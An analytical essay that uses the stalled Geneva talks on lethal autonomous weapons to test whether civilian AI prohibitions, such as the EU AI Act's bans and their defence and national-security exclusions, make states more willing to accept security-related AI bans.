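# The stalled autonomous weapons talks as a test of whether AI prohibitions hold in matters of national security

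## The weapons talks, the civilian bans and the claim being tested

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can find, select and attack a target, and kill people, without a human operating it. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that lets states ban or restrict particular kinds of arms. They have not yet agreed on any binding rules. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft a text, without deciding whether it will be binding.

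While those talks went on, legislators began to ban some civilian uses of AI. The European Union, for example, outlawed social scoring. One argument for such bans is that once states are used to forbidding some AI, they will find it easier to forbid AI that they value for their security, including the most capable systems. The weapons talks are an obvious test of that argument because armed forces want the weapons under discussion.

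### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead inside. Soldiers launch it, it circles over an area, and it dives when a target appears. In some versions an operator on the ground picks the target, while others select it using onboard sensors, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The second kind is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense of the term.

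An autonomous weapon does not need AI. Loitering munitions first appeared in the 1980s, and a weapon can act alone by following fixed rules. UNODA counts even the antipersonnel mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, since it needs no operator to set it off once it is armed. A weapon can also use AI without being autonomous, for example when a vision system only marks objects on a screen for a human operator. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore overlap with a ban on military AI but would not be the same thing.

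For most of the talks, states had no agreed description of the weapons they were discussing. They agreed on one on 4 September 2026, when the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report on three years of sessions. The "experts" are government delegations, and every party to the treaty may take part. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must result in loss of life, and all this must happen "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

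The loitering munition that finds its own target fits the formula. A munition that can also let its operator choose targets seems to fit too, even when the operator chooses every one, because the wording depends on what the system can do. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, calls the formula a mixed success. Sari worries most about the phrase "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may spot the target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance which equipment makes up "the weapon". States may therefore still disagree about which machines the agreed wording covers.

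### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text covers how states join and add to it. All of its weapons bans are in separate protocols attached to the treaty. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a state that joins the CCW has to accept at least two, as the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains. The treaty has been in force since December 1983, and the United Nations treaty record now lists 128 parties.

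The CCW's five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. States choose which protocols to join. In July 2023, when the CCW had 126 parties, UNODA counted 109 in the laser protocol and 97 in the one on unexploded munitions. The 1995 laser ban is the most encouraging precedent for supporters of a new treaty, because states agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon. States have not added a protocol since the one on unexploded munitions in 2003.

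The parties can add a protocol only by consensus, which here means that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN's disarmament office, that states often join a consensus while holding serious reservations about the text. But a single objection stops a decision, so in practice every party has a veto.

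A state that dislikes a proposed protocol could let the others adopt it and then decline to join. By objecting instead, it prevents any state from adopting the rule under the treaty, and it avoids the awkwardness of staying outside a ban that its allies have signed.

According to Ebo and Prizeman, states accept the consensus rule because disarmament directly affects national security, and many governments think that only an outcome everyone can accept will be credible and carried out. The rule has also kept the big military powers in the CCW talks, including governments that see no need for new law on autonomous weapons. But it slows progress and can obscure how many states oppose a proposal, because when one delegation objects, others that share its view can stay silent.

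The consensus rule also has a weaker basis than its effects suggest. IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from a peace research institute in Hamburg, traces it to 1980, when delegates adopted the CCW without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later meetings treated that as the precedent. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that because the procedure had never been decided on, it did not bind later conferences, which were free to choose another. The parties have never done so, and they have written consensus into the expert group's instructions.

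### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chair to call an informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" the new technology raised, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Digital Watch's running summary of the process. The parties held three such meetings before setting up the standing expert group.

The group meets infrequently and had ten days in 2022. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists what delegations proposed in that time: a legally binding instrument, a non-binding one, a clarification of existing law, and no further legal measures at all. Delegations had made much the same proposals in 2018. After nine years of talks, states had still not agreed on whether there should be a new rule, let alone what it should be.

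In 2023 the parties worked around that question by telling the group to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft that delegates called the rolling text, and the September 2026 report grew out of it. Two months after that report, the CCW held its Seventh Review Conference. The parties can set a new mandate at these conferences, which are normally five years apart. Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, wanted the mandate to launch negotiations on a binding protocol. The conference instead told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to the decision as quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms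 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the drafting is over.

| Date | What states did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings; the first took place in 2014 | Digital Watch |
| 2016 | Decided at the Fifth Review Conference to set up the expert group, which first met in November 2017 | Digital Watch |
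| 2019 | Endorsed guiding principles, eleven in all, which reaffirm that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons | UNODA |
| December 2021 | Told the group, at the Sixth Review Conference, to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | United Nations |
| November 2023 | Asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" | Digital Watch |
| September 2026 | Adopted the expert group's report, with a set of elements and the characterization in paragraph 25 | EJIL: Talk! |
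| November 2026 | Told the group, at the Seventh Review Conference, to elaborate an instrument by 2028 | Løvold |

The mandates do show some movement. The group's task went from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and then to "an instrument", which is at least a document that states could one day adopt. The verb setting out what the group should do changed much less. The parties had already told the group to "elaborate" in 2021, and "negotiate", the word treaty supporters wanted in 2026, was dropped on the last night of bargaining.

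A disagreement about law underlies the procedure. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. Russia holds that these rules cover autonomous weapons well enough. The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. JURIST reports that most of the governments at the November conference instead held that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind and that a binding instrument is needed to fill the gap.

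### The transfer claim and the challenge to it

A civilian AI prohibition is an enacted ban on a use of AI outside defence. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains several. Since February 2025 it has forbidden social scoring, meaning systems that rate people by their behaviour or personal traits and lead to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated setting. It also forbids, among other things, indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and most software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans apply to particular uses, so a developer can still sell the same underlying model for other purposes. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security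 purposes. The expert group had been meeting for more than seven years when the bans took effect, so they could have influenced only the latest part of the weapons talks.

A frontier capability ban, by contrast, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI above some level, or AI with some dangerous ability, whatever the purpose. The limit might be an amount of computing power used in training, or a test result, such as breaking into a defended computer network without human help. The ban would cover armies and intelligence services unless the drafters exempted them, and exempting the most powerful users would defeat much of the point. Governments would treat this as a security matter because a system that finds flaws in software can both protect a country's own networks and break into an enemy's. A government that gave up such a system would want to be sure that its rivals had done the same,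 and it would also lose civilian benefits in medicine and industry.

The transfer claim is that civilian AI bans make states more willing to accept bans on AI that matters to their security. The claim is causal, so it would not be enough for the same governments to favour both kinds of ban. A general taste for regulation could explain that. The civilian ban has to change what a state will accept later, perhaps because officials learn how to define and police forbidden AI, or because voters and ministers come to see a ban as a normal thing to ask for. The change also has to extend to matters where the state believes its own safety is at stake. A ban on social scoring that led only to further consumer protection would not support the claim.

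The challenge comes from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where states' security interests are at their strongest and more than a decade of negotiation has produced no binding rule. The talks had several advantages. The CCW exists to restrict weapons, and its parties had once banned a weapon before anyone used it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018, and in 2023 he urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. A majority of the governments at the review conference wanted binding law. On this argument, if those advantages could not overcome the resistance of the states with the most to lose from a ban, a European rule against social scoring is unlikely to make those states more willing to accept limits on frontier AI, which they may come to value more than any single weapon.

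People who followed the November conference disagree about how bad the result was. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called it a "significant achievement" while allowing that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark, founder of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had only agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year". Both descriptions fit the decision, which gives the expert group a document to write but places no new legal duty on any government until the parties adopt the document in binding form and states ratify it.

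## Theory: what a failure to agree can and cannot show

The Geneva talks could have stalled for at least three reasons, and each has different consequences for the transfer claim.

The irrelevance explanation is that civilian norms do not influence security decisions. A minister may sincerely object to computers rating citizens and still ignore that objection when choosing weapons for the army. If most ministers think this way, the transfer claim is false.

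The veto explanation is that civilian norms carry weight with most governments, but the CCW's consensus rule lets a few others block an agreement. The transfer claim could then be true of most states, though that would do little to help the CCW produce a treaty.

The exclusion explanation is that nobody extended the civilian norms to security. Legislators excluded defence from the bans, so armed forces have never had to follow them. If this is right, the talks did not test the transfer claim.

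A stall is likely under all three explanations, so it gives little reason to prefer one of them. Other evidence can separate them. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, a survey of research methods in political science, advises researchers to look for cases where rival theories predict different outcomes, and to state in advance what evidence would make them accept or reject a theory. For the weapons talks, the predictions are these:

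| Explanation | Votes | Drafts | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | States with civilian bans support a treaty no more often than similar states without them | Governments with civilian bans weaken the text as readily as others do | States with civilian bans buy and use autonomous weapons as readily as similar states |
| Veto | Where a majority can decide, states with civilian bans support limits more often, and more of them do so after enacting a ban | A few identifiable states remove strong wording that most delegations accept | Most states with civilian bans limit their own forces even without a treaty |
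| Exclusion | Civilian bans make no difference to votes | Civilian laws exempt defence, and delegates do not propose carrying the bans over | Armed forces carry on as before, but security bodies that a ban does cover change what they do |

A large majority in favour of a treaty would not by itself confirm the veto explanation. Many governments have no autonomous weapons to give up and would gain if the major military powers gave up theirs. They could vote for a treaty for that reason alone, whatever their views on civilian bans such as one on social scoring. A better test would compare states with similar armies and alliances, some with civilian bans and some without, or look at one state before and after it enacted a ban.

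The irrelevance and exclusion explanations predict the same votes, so telling them apart requires other evidence. One source is a security body that a civilian ban does cover, such as a police force. Another is the history of the exemptions. If legislators tried to include defence in a ban and defence ministries stopped them, a security interest overrode the civilian norm, which supports the irrelevance explanation. If nobody tried, the exclusion explanation looks more likely.

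### Hard cases and easy cases

Political scientists call a case "least likely" for a theory when they have good reason beforehand to expect the theory to fail there. If it succeeds anyway, they can be much more confident that it will hold in easier conditions. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric "if I can make it there I can make it anywhere". Conversely, a theory that fails in a "most likely" case, where conditions favour it, is probably unreliable elsewhere too.

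Levy argues that the other two outcomes, success in an easy case and failure in a hard one, should change confidence in a theory only modestly.

Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. A nuclear crisis ought to fit the theory that a government acts like a single rational decision-maker better than it fits theories in which bureaucratic routines and rivalries shape policy. Allison's evidence seemed to favor the bureaucratic theories. Scholars would have expected that result in a budget dispute, but finding it in a nuclear crisis led them to take those theories more seriously.

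The weapons talks look like a hard case for the transfer claim, because governments guard their security closely and any one of them could block a decision. If so, the stall should barely change anyone's view of what civilian bans can achieve in easier conditions.

The stall is therefore strong evidence against the claim only if the talks were an easy case. The advantages they started with give some reason to think they were.

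However, those advantages only made a ban more likely, without strengthening the link between civilian bans and security bans that the transfer claim asserts. Conditions for that link were poor, because the European Union's bans had applied for only 21 months when the review conference met, and the AI Act exempts defence. The talks were therefore a reasonable test of whether states would agree to ban a weapon by consensus, but a weak test of whether civilian bans make them more willing to do so.

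Success would have been ambiguous for the same reason. A binding protocol would have shown that states can accept a prohibition on AI that matters to their security. But diplomats and campaigners had worked towards one for more than a decade, and they might have got it without the AI Act.

### How much a single veto can show

A small calculation makes the point about hard cases more precise. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real government's behaviour.

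Suppose each of five states independently has a 0.5 chance of blocking a treaty. The talks succeed only if none of them blocks it, so the chance of a stall is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.97. Now suppose civilian norms have a large effect and halve each state's chance of blocking, to 0.25. The chance of a stall is still 1 − 0.75⁵, or 0.76.

A stall is therefore only 1.27 times as likely if civilian norms have no effect as if they halve every potential blocker's resistance. After a stall, someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should be 56 percent confident that the norms have no effect. Fairfield and Charman teach this kind of reasoning in their textbook on case studies, where the weight of evidence depends on how likely it is under each rival hypothesis.

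The result depends on the assumptions:

| Illustrative assumptions | Chance of a stall if norms do nothing | Chance of a stall if norms work | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent states; norms halve each chance of objecting | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.27 | 56% |
| Five states that always act together; norms halve the chance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 67% |
| Five independent states; norms cut each chance from 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 4.28 | 81% |
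| Five independent states; norms halve each chance, but blocking takes two objections | 0.81 | 0.37 | 2.21 | 69% |

Real governments probably fall somewhere between acting independently and acting as a bloc, since they consult each other and one can stay silent while another objects. So if civilian norms halved resistance, the stall would be weak evidence either way. It would be stronger evidence against the view that civilian bans nearly eliminate resistance, because a stall would be surprising if that were true.

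The review conferences of 2016 and 2021 were also disappointments, but they took place before the European bans existed, so they cannot show whether the bans had any effect.

The last row of the table shows what happens under a two-thirds rule if only the five states vote. One objector can no longer stop the others, so a stall is better evidence of widespread resistance. The difference would be much larger in the real CCW, where 43 states would have to vote no to defeat a proposal if all 128 parties voted. A stall would then be hard to blame on a handful of military powers, which would seriously weaken the veto explanation. But a successful vote would show less than a successful consensus, because the states that make the weapons could vote no and stay outside the treaty.

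### Why states rarely agree to limit arms

The 0.5 chance of blocking in the example is invented. Research on arms control gives some reason to think that states often refuse limits whatever their civilian laws are.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms, when doing so would let them settle their disputes on the same terms for less money. Each side's fear that the other will cheat doesn't fully explain this, because a state can let inspectors in to prove that it isn't cheating. The remaining question is why states don't do that more often.

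Their answer is that a visit to check that a military base holds no banned weapons can also reveal how to attack the base. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and then there is no deal.

In their model, the condition for deterring secret cheating is:

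δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it. The deal avoids the costs of arming and conflict, and S is the resulting surplus, which can reward the state that complies. G is how much better off a cheat would be with the new weapon than under the punishment for getting caught, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. When a weapon is more valuable or quicker to acquire, detection has to be better.

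Coe and Vaynman check the theory against history. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in places where spies could see them. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

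In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time and instead proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman's theory seems to apply to autonomous weapons, though they do not discuss them. Whether a drone chooses its own targets depends mostly on its software. An inspector who could read the software might also learn how to defeat the drone.

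Still, I doubt that inspections explain the whole stall. The CCW has no formal inspection system, yet its parties have adopted five protocols. A government worried mainly about cheating could have entered negotiations and asked for inspections. If monitoring was the main obstacle, the states that objected should have raised it often. Something else probably mattered more if they rejected binding rules before anyone had designed a way to check compliance.

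There are rival accounts of what prevents arms control agreements. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that adversaries have to be willing to negotiate before they can argue about monitoring. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes much further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order while its rivals want to upset it.

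That is too strong, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. It also doesn't fit the Geneva talks well, since the United States and Russia both opposed binding law there. Coe and Vaynman would add that rivals can agree without sharing aims or trusting each other if each can reliably see what the other is doing.

A footnote in Coe and Vaynman's article lends some unexpected support to the transfer claim. They note that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles, civilian and military. Violations would have been easy to spot because nobody would have had to tell an army truck from a commercial one. So a civilian ban can make a military ban easier to enforce, at least if both cover the same technology.

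Such a deal would have meant an economy without trucks, and the model leaves out deals of this kind. Today's civilian AI bans don't make autonomous drones easier to detect in the same way. A ban on social scoring, for example, still lets companies build the cameras, chips and vision software that a drone needs.

### Military value and workable rules

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons, from the medieval crossbow to cluster munitions, and examines why some worked. Inspections are only one part of its explanation.

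States first have to want a limit on a weapon, and they weigh its military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to stability. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have found it easier to give up using chemical weapons because chemical weapons are less decisive.

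The limit also has to be workable. It needs a clear line between what is allowed and forbidden, which armies can respect in war. States need some way to check whether others are complying. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

Autonomous weapons do badly on most of these points. Armed forces expect AI to be very valuable, and the technology is spreading widely. A "smart" missile can look the same as a "dumb" one, and a state could update a missile's software after the inspectors left. A ban is easier before armies depend on a weapon, but that advantage shrinks as they deploy more autonomous systems.

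This suggests that the talks might well have stalled even if civilian norms were having some effect. The stall supports the irrelevance explanation less than it may seem to, because a norm could reduce a government's resistance without outweighing the weapon's military value.

Scharre and Lamberth also argue something close to the transfer claim, that successful limits often build on earlier ones. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines probably helped states agree to ban cluster munitions in 2008, and ancient rules against poison probably helped the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons.

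But the earlier norms in these examples were already about weapons or war. Civilian and military rules can differ a great deal. Police forces regularly use expanding bullets, which many states have agreed not to use in war, and they may use riot control agents on crowds, though armies may not use them on enemy soldiers. So states can agree to a military ban without first having a civilian one. These two police examples cannot show what happens when the civilian ban comes first, because civilian use stayed legal in both.

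Civilian bans may also fail to carry over because enforcement works differently between states. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that a government can force a company to obey domestic law, but no outside authority can force a state to obey an arms control agreement. States mostly rely on reciprocity, where each holds back because the other does. Fining companies for social scoring therefore doesn't teach officials how to reassure a rival army.

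The main weakness of Scharre and Lamberth's framework is that it explains past outcomes more easily than it predicts new ones. They admit that states banned blinding lasers even though there is no obvious reason to think being blinded is worse than being killed. An analyst who can choose among military value, horribleness and four kinds of feasibility could explain almost any outcome. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a test that could prove the transfer claim wrong.

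They also measure success by what states do, and find that an agreement's legal status has made little difference. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement, while states have broken binding treaties in wartime. A protocol is therefore not necessary for restraint and would not guarantee it.

### Norms that form in military practice

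In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that norms form when armed forces and companies develop, test and use weapons, and not only through the public debate that researchers usually study. They question whether negotiations are the main place to look for norms.

They distinguish fundamental norms, which are standards of what is morally or legally right (such as respect for human rights), from procedural norms, which are standards of what works well in an organisation (such as efficiency). Over time, people can come to treat what works as what is right. Their example is the American drone programme, which officials defended as precise and safe for American troops. It won broad public acceptance while its legality remained in dispute.

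The abstract of a paper for the British International Studies Association's annual meeting (BISA 2021) describes how decades of operating air defence systems created a "silent norm" about how much human control is enough. The norm came from the way crews used the equipment, not from public debate among states. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss argue that autonomous weapons have already changed norms on the use of force while the UN talks drag on.

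If this is right, civilian AI bans would not easily shape military norms, because they affect companies and public agencies, while the relevant norms form among weapons engineers, commanders and crews. The theory would also help explain why the talks stalled. Bode and Huelss warned in 2018 that existing practice could make it harder to agree on binding rules.

But deploying autonomous weapons may not cause a state to resist a ban. A state that values these weapons will probably both deploy them and oppose a ban, even if deployment has no effect on its norms. The evidence for a causal link would be better if a state's position hardened after its forces began using such a weapon and internal records connected the two.

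The 2018 article sets out a research programme and illustrates it with existing weapons, but does not attempt that kind of test. One of these weapons is South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot, which could in theory select and fire at a person by itself, though according to the article it is unclear how easily the robot could switch to that mode. Examples like this show that the technology exists, but not that anyone's idea of acceptable force has changed.

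Bode and Huelss also acknowledge that the drone practices they describe fall well short of customary international law, which requires both widespread state practice and a belief that the law requires or permits it. Military practices may make a treaty harder to negotiate, but states could still legally adopt one.

Public debate has had some effect too. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) considers practice and public deliberation together as ways of making norms, and Bode (2025) notes that various international initiatives now recognise the principle of human control over the use of force. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument in which only practice makes norms.

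Agreement on the principle does not determine how much control an operator has in practice. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says designers often settle this when they decide what a system will show its operator and how the operator can question it. Once the system is in use, people can make only limited changes.

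## Legal texts: where civilian AI prohibitions stop at defence and national security

Whether exclusion or irrelevance is the better explanation depends partly on whether anyone tried to apply the civilian bans to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The laws and their earlier drafts provide some evidence.

### The European bans

Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) originally listed eight prohibited practices, including social scoring, face scraping and reading emotions at work or school. It also bans AI that harms people by manipulating them, or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. It prohibits using AI to predict from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime, or to infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data like faces. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except in defined situations.

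In a 2021 working paper on the first draft, the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws, described the bans as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation".

Two more prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that added them, bars companies from marketing a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces it.

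This ban comes closer to proposals for frontier AI than anything in the original list, because it makes a developer responsible for what other people can do with a general-purpose system. But according to the regulation's preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" of image generators. A developer who adds adequate safeguards can keep the capability, whereas a frontier capability ban would prohibit the capability itself.

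Officials have so far had little chance to learn how to police forbidden AI under these bans. The first bans became enforceable in August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans first applied, found that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

### What "exclusively" does

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act in so far as companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved (quoted from *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). The Act therefore does not cover a private contractor doing intelligence work, but it would cover a defence ministry that used AI for a purpose unrelated to defence or security.

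Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, covers what happens when a system moves between users. Suppose a company writes a program that scrapes photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition database, which Article 5 forbids.

If the company sells the program only to an intelligence service, for national security work, the Act does not apply. If the service then lends it to the police to investigate burglaries, the Act applies and the police are responsible for complying. They cannot use the program, because the practice is banned. If the company offers it to both the police and the intelligence service from the start, the product falls under the Act and the sale to the police is illegal, but the intelligence service can still use its copy.

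The Act's exclusion also applies when an army takes software made for shops or police forces and uses it for military purposes.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion less than it first appears to. A company can't escape the Act just by adding a military customer, but the Act still doesn't stop that customer from doing what it forbids everyone else to do.

The reach of the bans depends heavily on who decides that a purpose is "national security". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans emphasise reading the exclusions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. That may be hard because, as *The AI Act National Security Exception* (also published on Verfassungsblog) points out, national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. When police and a domestic intelligence service work together against a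 suspected terrorist cell, a ban could apply to the police officers but not to the intelligence officers working with them.

### The ban that covers the police

Police forces are the main security bodies that the European bans bind, so they are a better test of the norm than armies are. The rule on live face recognition forbids police to scan people in public places and match them against a database as they pass, with three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of certain crimes, such as abduction and trafficking. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable", in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

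A member state can use these exceptions only if it first passes a law allowing the practice, and the police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority before they start.

The ban on police face recognition had exceptions from the beginning. The Commission's original proposal contained four prohibitions, and the Council's 2021 paper labelled the other three "absolute". In 2023 the European Parliament voted to make the face recognition ban absolute too, but the exceptions were back in the final law after negotiations with the member governments.

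Security arguments therefore weakened this ban but did not defeat it. Police may not scan a crowd just because doing so might be useful, and legislators accepted that restriction on an agency whose job is public safety. That counts against at least the strongest form of the irrelevance explanation. The result is modest, though, because a government that restrains its own police gives up nothing to a foreign rival.

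### How the exclusion got into the Act

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, excluded AI developed or used only for military purposes, but did not exclude national security. The Council, representing the governments, pushed to add that exclusion, while the Parliament's 2023 version still excluded only the military. The Council's position prevailed. The article on Verfassungsblog places the agreement on Article 2(3) in the final stages of the "trilogue", the closed negotiations between the three institutions.

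The military exclusion became broader as well. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed a compromise text that gave a justification for excluding defence. ECNL (2022), an organisation that works on the law affecting civil society groups, complained that the justification did not make clear whether the exclusion would cover systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell to armies, or activities that need no lethal force, such as peacekeeping.

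The final text seems to settle both points in the armed forces' favour. It excludes military systems regardless of who makes them, and recital 24 mentions AI used in lethal force together with "other AI systems in the context of military and defence activities".

While legislators widened the exemption for security agencies, they made the law stricter for civilian uses. The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities, but the final version also bans it by private companies.

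Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the exclusion for national security on the grounds that the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and that security agencies have special operational needs. For military AI, the recital adds that public international law is the more appropriate legal framework.

The argument about responsibility explains only part of the exclusion. It has some force because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. But according to *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the clause went against earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government ordering telecoms companies to hand over data could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Legislators could probably have applied at least some of the AI bans to companies working for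 intelligence services, but the governments chose a wider exclusion than the court's rulings required.

The EU has also attached a condition to its funding of military AI. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control. Member states can still build such weapons with their own money. The rule predates the AI Act, so the Act's bans can't have inspired it, but it shows that European legislators could limit military AI when they wanted to.

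### The same line in other texts

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty sets general duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not itself prohibit particular uses of AI, but it requires parties to consider whether some need a ban.

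Under Article 3, a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. According to the European Commission (2025), those activities must still be consistent with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention altogether, in line with the Council of Europe's Statute.

That Statute dates from 1949. The diplomats who wrote the AI convention inherited the defence exclusion and would have needed a different organisation to remove it, so the exclusion is not evidence of what they thought of military AI.

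The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention chose to exempt national security, and people contested that choice. During the drafting, CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) set out the position of the international non-governmental organisations that take part in the Council's work. It started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no blanket exemption for national security. Governments can restrict some rights on that ground, but they must show that the restriction is lawful and necessary. The drafters could have followed that model. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the adopted text a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever type of entity does the work.

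The UN General Assembly drew a similar boundary. Its March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it covers only the "non-military domain". The Assembly applied the same limit in August 2025 when it set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. It addresses military AI in separate resolutions, partly because UN bodies already existed for disarmament. A delegate who wanted to extend a civilian rule to weapons would therefore have to start again in another forum.

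National laws have similar clauses. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI developed and used only for national defence or national security. The law has no list of banned uses, so the exclusion frees the armed forces from duties such as managing risk and labelling AI output. Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, is closer to the European one because it prohibits some conduct, including using faked people or events to manipulate the public in seriously harmful ways. It also excludes AI used solely for defence and security.

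### The American list of 2024

The main counterexample is American. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which governed AI in the computer systems used for intelligence, military command and similar work. These are the activities that the European texts leave out. It prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

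- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised their legal rights, such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex, disability or religion
- detect or infer someone's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
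- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without sufficient warning to the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Two of the items, on emotions and on biometric traits, closely resembled bans in the AI Act. The one on emotions was broader than the Act's ban in one respect, because it was not limited to workplaces and schools. So a security establishment can accept prohibitions much like the civilian ones, at least in writing.

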